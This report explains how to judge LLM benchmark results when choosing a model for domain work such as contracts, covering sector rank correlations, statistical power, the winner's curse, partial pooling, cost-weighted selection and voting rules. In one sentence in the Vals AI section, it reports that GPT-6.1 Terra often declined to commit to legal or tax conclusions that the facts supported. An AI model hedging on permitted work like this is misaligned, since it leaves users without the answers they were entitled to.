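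Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single overall score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is in effect a measure of general capability.

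The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if, for their general level, they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agentic coding.

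About half the variance is a lot for one common factor to explain, but the rest reflects particular strengths and noise. The factor's true share may be a little lower, because many models had no scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI filled those gaps with the scores of similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks agree more than they would with complete data.

The largest of these studies reaches much the same picture by another route. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that used six benchmarks. They compared six theories of how the results fit together. The one they preferred gives each model a general ability *g* and a separate ability *s* for each benchmark. The chance of a correct answer is then

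P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*g* + β*s* − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the item, and α and β measure how much it depends on each ability.

The general ability rose steadily with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific abilities barely changed. One exception was the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, which also rose with size. Models trained for chat and instructions scored much higher on the ability specific to following instructions, but lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The researchers suspect a trade-off, though their data cannot show that the training caused it.

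Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving a model improves it everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers have enough money and customers to work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds.

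The difference matters to a buyer with unusual documents. In a deep world, a better general score should carry over to contracts under a legal system that no developer has thought about, but in a contingent one it may carry over poorly. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, and sees stronger evidence in the companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries.

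### How both can be true

The studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because a correlation of 0.68 already allows many crossovers. If the scores in two domains follow a joint bell curve, a rank correlation of ρ implies that a share

arccos(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

of pairs change order. For Epoch AI's 0.68 between categories, that is about 25%. For 0.79 within a category, it is about 20%. BenchHub's 29.5%, from two subjects that probably differ more than most, is only slightly higher. One group of researchers looked at the pairs that kept their order and called the agreement high, and the other looked at those that didn't.

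The best model can differ between two rankings even when their correlation is much higher. In this invented example, the legal department compares five models on a general benchmark and on its own contracts.

| | General score | Rank | Contracts reviewed correctly | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 1 | 88% | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 82% | 2 | 96% | 1 | 1 |
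| Model C | 74% | 3 | 85% | 3 | 0 |
| Model D | 65% | 4 | 79% | 4 | 0 |
| Model E | 51% | 5 | 70% | 5 | 0 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The general benchmark ranks nine of the ten pairs of models correctly, but a department that followed it would choose Model A, which makes 12 errors in 100 contracts, over Model B, which makes 4. If D and E were swapped instead, the correlation would also be 0.9, but the department would still choose the best model.

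With more models, the top model can fall further at the same correlation. If the first of 15 models drops to eighth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is again exactly 0.9.

The correlation between two domains' rankings also depends on which models are included. Suppose five current models all beat five old ones in both domains, but within each generation the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation across all ten models is still 0.76, entirely because the current models beat the old ones. It therefore doesn't help a buyer who has already ruled out the old models choose among the current ones.

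Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Buyers, too, are usually choosing among models of similar ability, and increasingly so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between the top models.

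In the leaderboard study, Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of published score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But only one of the around 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. Many entries on the leaderboard were slight variants of the same few models, so models next to each other in the ranking differed very little. A general score was therefore useful for finding the best few hundred models but not for choosing among them.

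BenchHub provides the most direct evidence about closely matched models. It compared pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other. The median overall gap in these pairs was 1.2 points, but the average gap within a subject, ignoring which model was ahead, was typically 4.7 points. Random error accounts for some of the gap within subjects. Still, when two models score nearly the same overall, the difference a buyer will notice is usually the one in their own domain.

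### Who led where in November 2026

The best current test comes from Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmarks of professional work. Its *Vals Index* (2026) averages the results for finance, coding, law and tax, weighting each sector by its share of the American economy. Finance gets 52% of the weight, coding 37%, law 8% and tax 3%. The figures below are for 25 November. The finance column averages two benchmarks and the coding column three, while the two law benchmarks appear separately.

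| | Overall | Finance | Coding | Legal research | Legal documents | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **70.1%** | **73.4%** | **78.2%** | 46.2% | 5.0% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 48.1% | 10.4% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69.2% | 72.5% | 72.5% | **56.3%** | 19.6% | **54.9%** |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.8% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 55.8% | 17.5% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 50.5% | 9.2% | 44.5% |
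| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 71.3% | 69.1% | 54.8% | **27.1%** | 49.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 66.4% | 68.4% | 75.1% | 42.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% |

Fable 5.2 leads overall and in finance and coding, but it ranks 11th in law and 10th in tax among the 15 models for which Vals AI gives a breakdown. It trails Gemini 4 Neon by 23 points in tax, but this lowers its total by only 0.7 points because tax has little weight. Its lead of less than six points in coding adds 2.1 points. The index approximates economic importance, as Vals AI intended, but a law firm that chose the top model would get one of the weaker ones for legal work.

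The legal documents column comes from a benchmark that has models produce finished legal work. Its low scores apparently reflect strict marking, since the best model on the test met 96.3% of the individual criteria. Fable 5.2's 5% means that far fewer of its documents pass than Argon's, not that 95% of its legal work is useless.

How well do the four sectors agree? Averaging the two law benchmarks and ranking the 15 models in each sector gives the following results.

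| Sectors compared | Rank correlation | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Law and tax | 0.80 | 19% |
| Finance and coding | 0.42 | 35% |
| Coding and law | −0.33 | 63% |

Models' results in law and tax correlate about as strongly as their results on two benchmarks in the same Epoch AI category. Coding and law are negatively correlated, and in most pairs of these models, the one that is better at coding is worse at law. The correlation between coding and tax is close to zero.

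These correlations would probably be higher across all 43 models on the index, because the top 15 excludes models that are weak at both coding and finance, and a model that is weak at coding has to make up for it in finance to be included. But the lower figures are more relevant to a buyer who shortlists leading models, since that buyer is making the same selection.

The pattern closely follows which developer made the model, as Claudiness did. In tax, the four Gemini 4 models score between 49% and 55%, the three Claude models between 32% and 45%, and the four OpenAI models between 21% and 25%. OpenAI's low scores may come partly from a habit rather than a lack of knowledge. In *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, Vals AI reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, often declined to commit to a legal or tax conclusion that the facts supported, and lost marks for it.

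An upgrade can also raise a model's total score while lowering its scores in some domains. When Moonshot AI replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its score on the index rose by nearly ten points, and its score on one coding benchmark rose from 17% to 64%. But it fell from 46% to 38% in legal research and from 33% to 25% in tax. A law firm that switched because of the higher total would have got a worse research assistant. This also supports the contingent view, since a single underlying ability would have raised the coding, legal research and tax scores together.

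Even "law" may be too broad a domain. On Vals AI's Legal Index, which divides the work by practice area, Gemini 4 Neon was first with 78.4%. When the Legal Index came out, Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's main index but ranked 20th on the legal one. Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, entered the Legal Index in fourth place, although it cost only 15 cents a test to run on the main index, compared with almost $18 for Fable 5.2. On 262 questions about American immigration law, a different model led: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 75.4% against 72.1% for the next model. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) ranks yet another model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, first at helping people handle a legal problem without a lawyer.

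Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), which covers an older academic test of legal reasoning, had Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October with 88.6% and the top three models within 0.3 points of one another. A legal department that looked only at this list would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. None of these tests closely matches work on supplier contracts, so the department should use them to draw up a shortlist and then try several models on its own files.

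The leader in finance also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 leads the finance part of the main index by about one point, while Gemini 4 Neon scores highest, at 68.3%, on Vals AI's separate Finance Index, which includes tax. Claude Opus 5.5 leads a test of coaching households through money problems, although the top twelve models are within 2.4 points of each other. In science, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks only eighth on the main index but leads the Science Index with 68.4%, ahead of the older GPT-6 Astra at 65.1% and Fable 5.2 at 63.7%.

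Some of these leads are too small to rely on. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. On the Vals Index, stricter marking of one coding benchmark moved Gemini 4 Neon from second place to third. But chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap in tax.

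Buyers have less benchmark evidence to go on in medicine. The Vals Index has no medical sector, and the only healthcare benchmark on Vals AI's November list is MedQA, which Vals AI describes as a test of bias in medical questions. A hospital could still use the general indexes to rule out weak models, but the results for law and tax suggest that it should not expect those indexes to identify the best of the strong ones.

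## How can a real domain difference be told from noise?

Suppose Model A gets 90 of 100 contract questions right and Model B gets 87. On another 100 questions, the order could easily reverse. If the same three-point gap came from several thousand questions, the order would probably hold on a new set of that size. A benchmark's contract score is more relevant to the legal department than its overall score, but it is less precise because it comes from far fewer questions.

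The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the test had contained a different random set of items of the same kind. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* items, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.95 points on 1,000 items and 3 points on 100. Dividing a test into ten equal domains makes the standard error for each domain about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). The true accuracy usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so a score of 90% on 100 contract questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84% to 96%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model never makes mistakes.

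*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. Model A did better on those 100 questions, and no statistical test is needed to show that. But the department needs to know accuracy on the wider range, because its own contracts aren't on the benchmark.

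### How many items does a comparison need?

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If each model answers its own separate set of items, the number needed per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* and *b* are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. To tell 90% from 87%, the department would need about 1,770 items per model. With 100 items each, it could reliably detect only a gap as wide as 90% against 75%.

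Benchmarks usually test both models on the same items, so their results can be compared item by item. Items that both models get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such an item right.

Suppose the models disagree on 9% of questions, with only A right on 6% and only B right on 3%. On 100 questions, A wins the disagreements 6 to 3, and nine tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about half the time. On 780 questions, A wins by about 47 to 23, and the same number of tosses would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. For the paired sample size, the square bracket in the formula becomes the share of disagreements minus the squared accuracy gap, or 0.09 − 0.03². This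 gives about 780 questions, less than half the unpaired number.

The saving is typical. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of results and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of multiplying an unpaired calculator's output by one minus the correlation between the models' results. With three widely used tools or formulas, this shortcut gives about half the number of items needed.

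Most departments will have fewer than 780 contract questions, but they may not need to detect a three-point gap. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) suggests choosing an indifference margin, such as two points, and testing whether the gap is larger than that. This also guards against treating a trivial difference as important because a very large test made it statistically significant.

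### How many leaderboard gaps pass?

Kotawala applied the paired formula to public leaderboards. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many items a test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the 5% level, and called the pair "unresolved" if the benchmark had fewer items than that. This is stricter than ordinary significance, because the gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. The leader in an unresolved pair may still be the better model.

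The first set of results compared five small open-weight models in pairs on four tasks, for 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less. All comparisons with gaps above five points were resolved. The second set covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. Even with the benchmark's 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were unresolved.

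Those counts treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. But if a model is unusually good at chemistry, a thousand chemistry questions will mostly show the same thing a thousand times. Kotawala therefore repeated the analysis with MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, multiplying the required number of items by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the average number of questions per subject (about 859) and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the gap between the models is on questions from the same subject. The number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six out of nine.

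For example, the fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to establish. Their ICC was only 0.036, but because each subject had so many questions, it raised the requirement about thirtyfold, to 13,621. Most of the gap came from particular subjects. So a real domain difference can make the overall ranking less certain, at least for a buyer whose subject isn't on the test. Fourteen subjects is a small sample, but when Kotawala resampled them, at least five pairs of models were unresolved 99.9% of the time.

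Neuhof and Benjamini found the same thing in older results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects. The models' ranks were clearly distinct when they treated every answer as independent, but when they treated each subject as one observation, the plausible ranks overlapped and three different models could have been fourth. Their companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), compares the models within individual subjects. The models fell into several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but all 15 were statistically indistinguishable in abstract algebra, so picking the "best" one for algebra was more or less random.

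### The winner's curse

So far the department has compared two models it picked in advance. More often, a buyer sorts by the contract column and takes the top model. That model is probably both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each answers its own 100 items. The standard error of each score is 3.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 5.5 points too high. The department sees 90.5% and expects 9 or 10 errors per 100 contracts, but gets about 15.

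The overstatement is smaller when the models are tested on the same items. If the test happens to contain easy contracts, all ten scores rise together, so only luck specific to one model helps it win. If the results of every pair of models have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.6, it falls from 5.5 points to about 3.5.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on 14 real benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models on it and checked how far the winner's score exceeded that model's score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. Their results for LiveBench, which covered the same 81 models throughout, show what happens when a benchmark is split:

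| LiveBench tasks | Number | Top score | Adjusted | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The overall leader is clear, but in instruction following, the top score is almost four points too high, and the results can't distinguish the top 19 models from one another.

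To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It doesn't account for variation between runs of the same model, and it can overcorrect when the true gaps are about as large as the noise.

Overall rankings have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 real software problems, Xu and colleagues put 13 of 173 entries in the leading group and estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found that the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time in simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A shortlist had to contain between 8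 and 35 models to include the best one with 95% confidence.

Rankings based on votes are no more reliable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In an older Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

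That figure describes a worst case, since removing two random votes would almost never matter. It mainly shows that the top two were practically tied. Basketball results are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

Disagreement between voters isn't always noise. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages and found that nearly two thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out. Some of those voters may have wanted different things from a model.

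Developers can also exploit the winner's curse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing one, which came second. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard errors above that variant's true rating. A buyer who tries many prompts and reports the best result makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. The simplest remedy is to choose a model on one set of contracts and measure its error rate on a fresh set.

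### Many domains, many chances to be wrong

A 5% significance level means that two equally good models will appear to differ in about one test out of 20. If the department compares them in 20 independent domains, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ten models form 45 pairs, which makes 900 comparisons across the 20 domains, and about 45 of those comparisons would look significant even if all the models were identical.

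The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 domains, each *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good) must be below 0.25%. Holm's slightly less strict method compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

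Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a larger sample. Under Bonferroni's correction for 20 domains, telling 90% from 87% takes about 1,480 paired items in each domain instead of 780. In Kotawala's first set of results, correcting for all 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

The legal department can avoid most of the correction for multiple comparisons by choosing contracts as its domain before it looks at the results, because it then makes only one comparison per pair of models. A reader who scans 20 domains for something surprising needs the full correction.

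### Partial pooling

With only 25 contract items, the department has two unsatisfactory numbers. The contract score is relevant but noisy, and the overall score is precise but may not apply to contracts. Partial pooling is a middle course between trusting only the average and trusting only the slice. It takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = *γ* × domain score + (1 − *γ*) × overall score, with *γ* = σ²/(σ² + *d*).

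Here *d* is the squared standard error of the domain score, and σ is the typical gap between the model's true accuracy in a domain and its overall accuracy. Suppose a model scores 88% overall and 76% on contracts, and σ is 5 points.

| Contract items | Standard error | Weight on contract score (*γ*) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.5 points | 0.37 | 83.5% |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 0.70 | 79.6% |
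| 400 | 1.6 points | 0.90 | 77.1% |

With 25 items, the 12-point shortfall could be largely bad luck, so the estimate moves most of the way back to 88%. With 400 items, the estimate stays close to 76%.

σ is estimated from the data. If every domain has 25 items and the model's domain scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, their variance is about 67. Sampling noise accounts for 42 of that (6.5 squared), which leaves 25 for real differences between domains, so σ is 5. If the scores varied no more than noise alone would produce, σ would be zero and the best estimate for every domain would be the overall score.

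The same method works for the gap between two models. Suppose A leads B by 2 points overall but trails by 8 points on 50 contract items, because B was right on five of the six items where they disagreed. The standard error of that gap is 4.8 points. If the true gap typically varies by 3 points between domains, the contract result gets a weight of 0.28, and A's estimated deficit on contracts is 0.8 points instead of 8. The department should treat the two as tied on contracts until it has more data.

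*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested partial pooling by drawing small samples from large question sets and comparing the estimates with accuracy on the full sets. The method pulled each topic's score towards a prediction based on the model and the topic, rather than towards a plain average. Its squared error was 30% lower on average than that of the raw topic scores, and its confidence intervals were 20% narrower. The gains came mostly from topics with few questions. On one collection where most topics had many questions, the raw scores were slightly more accurate.

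Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they ask whether a drug works better in some groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better than separate estimates for each group.

Pooling improves estimates on average, but it can be badly wrong about a domain that is unusual. If the model's true accuracy on contracts is 76%, the pooled estimate from 25 items leads the department to expect about 16 errors per 100 contracts when it will get 24. One improvement is to pool towards similar work. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes a version that uses a hierarchy of domains, so that a contract score could draw on results from other legal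 tasks before results from coding. But when missed clauses are expensive, the department should also look at the raw score and collect more contracts.

Those contracts should be a random sample. Kawano and colleagues sampled responses from conversations that users had rated, deliberately drawing rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. As the sample grew, the resulting bias didn't shrink, and the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more often. A department that checks only the files its lawyers complain about would have the same problem, and partial pooling wouldn't solve it.

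### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

A domain difference can be statistically significant and still have nothing to do with the models' ability. One cause is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. If the coding questions have leaked but the contract questions haven't, the model will seem especially strong at coding, and adding more leaked questions will only make that strength look more certain. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme that keeps its data hidden from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*, experts in a field can contribute their own datasets and get back a comparison of leading models.

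Grading errors can also be concentrated in one domain. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025, after finding that its software had rejected some correct answers to a mathematics test because of their formatting. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 points, and the order of the top 20 changed substantially. Some models had looked weak at mathematics because of how they wrote their answers. Before acting on a surprising result for contracts, someone in the legal department should read the answers the grader marked wrong.

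## How should category results be combined into a choice?

A buyer who knows what work a model will do, and what its mistakes will cost, can turn the category results into a single figure. The expected cost of errors per task is

Σ *w* × *e* × *c*,

where *w* is a category's share of the buyer's tasks, *e* is the model's error rate in that category and *c* is the average cost of one error there. The buyer adds what each model costs to run and picks the lowest total. If a category has few test items, *e* should be the partially pooled estimate instead of the raw rate.

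Suppose the legal department's company wants to use one of the two invented models from the start of this report for all its work. Out of every 1,000 tasks, 800 are coding, 100 are contracts and 100 are Korean texts. Coding errors cost $20 each on average because automated tests catch most of them. An error in a Korean text costs $50, and an error in a contract costs $500.

| | Tasks | Cost per error | Model A: errors | Model A: cost | Model B: errors | Model B: cost |
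|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 800 | $20 | 80 | $1,600 | 160 | $3,200 |
| Contracts | 100 | $500 | 40 | $20,000 | 18 | $9,000 |
| Korean text | 100 | $50 | 34 | $1,700 | 25 | $1,250 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | **154** | **$23,300** | **203** | **$13,450** |

Model A makes fewer errors, but Model B's errors cost almost $10,000 less.

The $500 cost per contract error is a guess, so the company should work out how wrong it would have to be to change the choice. Model A saves $1,600 on coding and loses $450 on Korean texts, which puts it $1,150 ahead before contracts. It makes 22 more contract errors than Model B, so it is cheaper overall only if a contract error costs less than $1,150/22, or about $52. Model B is cheaper at any higher figure, so the company doesn't need to know whether the true cost is $300 or $3,000.

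The mix of work has a tipping point too. Keep Korean texts at 10% of tasks and let contracts make up a share *s*, with coding as the rest. If all errors cost the same, the models are level when

10(0.9 − *s*) = 22*s* + 9 × 0.1,

which gives *s* = 25%. Model A is better below that share and Model B above it. With the dollar costs included, the equation becomes 2(0.9 − *s*) = 110*s* + 4.5 × 0.1, and the tipping point falls to 1.2%. Even a company that reviews only two contracts in every 100 tasks should choose Model B.

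Zellinger and Thomson (2025) show one way to estimate a figure like $500. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, they define the "price of error" as the most a buyer would pay to avoid one mistake, and they use medical diagnosis as an example. They take $500,000 as the average payout in a malpractice suit and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, which gives $333 per error. The same passage also puts the price at about $1,000, which doesn't match the calculation. Either figure is probably far too low for a hospital, because it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

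Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best model often stays the same. Sometimes the weights hardly affect the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, ranks 13 models on nine measures. Its developers left out measures one at a time, rebalanced them and replaced the average with a median. None of these changes reversed the order of more than one of the 78 pairs of models, and the top three stayed the same.

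### Letting the categories vote

A leaderboard's publisher can't use the cost formula, because every reader has different work and different costs. One apparently neutral alternative is to treat each category as a voter and rank one model above another if it wins in most categories. Add a third model to the example:

| | Coding | Contracts | Korean text | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
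| Model A | 90% | 60% | 66% | 72.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 82% | 75% | 79.0% |
| Model C | 85% | 55% | 80% | 73.3% |

Model A beats Model C in coding and contracts. Model C beats Model B in coding and Korean text. Model B beats Model A in contracts and Korean text. Each model loses to another by two categories to one, so the majority results form a cycle with no winner.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. With at least three models and two categories, no rule that uses only the categories' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

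- It produces a consistent overall ranking, without cycles, whatever the category rankings look like.
- If every category places one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the categories order those two, and not on which other models are on the list.
- No single category always decides the result.

Majority voting breaks the first condition, and ranking models by coding alone breaks the last. Many rules that publishers use break the third, including the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every model it beats in each category. With only Models A and B, B wins by two points to one. When Model C joins, all three have three points. If C's developer then enters Model D, a variant that scores one point lower than C in every category, C has six points, A has five, B has four and D has three. Adding D has moved C into first place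 and A ahead of B, although the category scores of A, B and C haven't changed.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND ARROW*, found both problems in real results from HELM MMLU, which tests older models on 57 subjects. They treated different measures of performance within a subject as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. In world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. They searched the 57 subjects and found cycles in 51 and reversals of this kind in 44.

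### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. An average also uses the size of each gap, so it can avoid both cycles and interference from other models: adding Model D doesn't change the averages of A and B. But the publisher has to decide how much a point in one category is worth in another. An equal-weight average treats ten points in coding as worth ten points in contracts, which is a strong assumption about a buyer's business. The cost formula also requires an assumption of this kind, but bases it on the buyer's own figures.

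Ranks are still useful when scores have no common scale, such as accuracy and response time. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, collected eight voting rules for this purpose. Five of them give the following results for Models A to D:

| Rule | What counts | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | A, B and C tie |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1 and 0 points by place | C |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 points by place | C |
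| Copeland | Models beaten minus models lost to, by majority | A and C tie |
| Minimax | The smallest worst defeat | A, B and C tie |

Model B has the highest average but doesn't win outright under any of these rules, because they treat its 22-point lead in contracts like a one-point lead. The size of that lead matters a lot to a company that loses $500 on each contract error.

Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to GLUE, an old set of language tests with 30 leaderboard entries. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places, depending on the rule. They also started with two random entries, added others one at a time and counted how often an addition reversed the order of the first two. This happened about eight times per run with Borda, nine with Dowdall and three with Copeland, but never with the average. Mean win rate, another common leaderboard score, always produces the same ranking as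 Borda, so it has the same weakness. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a plain majority comparison of two models avoids this weakness because it uses only those two models' results.

How tests are grouped matters under any of these rules. If a benchmark has three coding tests and one contract test, coding gets three votes. One remedy in *VOTE'N'RANK* is to divide each group's vote equally among its tests, so each coding test counts for a third of a vote.

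Gordienko and colleagues took another way out. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every conceivable set of rankings, but real rankings may never form a cycle. They tested for three patterns that guarantee this:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it. With three models, this means that at least one is never ranked last. The example fails because B is last in coding, C in contracts and A in Korean text.
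- Group-separable rankings: any set of models splits into two groups that no voter mixes. If every category placed all the Claude models above all the Gemini models or the reverse, the two families would form such groups.
- Near-consensus: any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee a consistent majority ranking only when the number of voters is odd.

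Across about 199,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was this high largely because four of the six measures were nearly identical versions of accuracy. Voting with three of those four always gave a consistent ranking, while voting with one accuracy measure, speed and brevity did so 81% of the time. Cycles are therefore uncommon in any one comparison, though a search through enough combinations will find some in most subjects. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles in its own data. When two voting rules disagree, it suggests checking for uninformative measures before blaming the rule.

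When none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority results still form a consistent ranking, then whether one model beats all the others. If neither is true, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and the buyer chooses within that group according to their own priorities. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine-learning repository, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had one model that beat all the others. In 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

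In the example, the procedure doesn't rule out any model. It keeps Model D because D beats B in coding and Korean text, even though C beats D in every category. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) argues against forcing every candidate into one order. A publisher could report that C is better than D in every category and leave the other comparisons to readers, who know how much each kind of error matters to them.

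### When a category score is missing

All these methods assume that every model has a score in every category. Suppose Model C's contract score of 55% were missing and the leaderboard averaged the other two. Model C's average would rise from 73.3% to (85 + 80)/2, or 82.5%, and it would take first place from Model B. In general, leaving out a score *x* changes an equal-weight average *m* of *k* categories by (*m* − *x*)/(*k* − 1). A model therefore gains whenever the missing score is below its average, so a developer who can choose which results to publish has a reason to withhold the bad ones.

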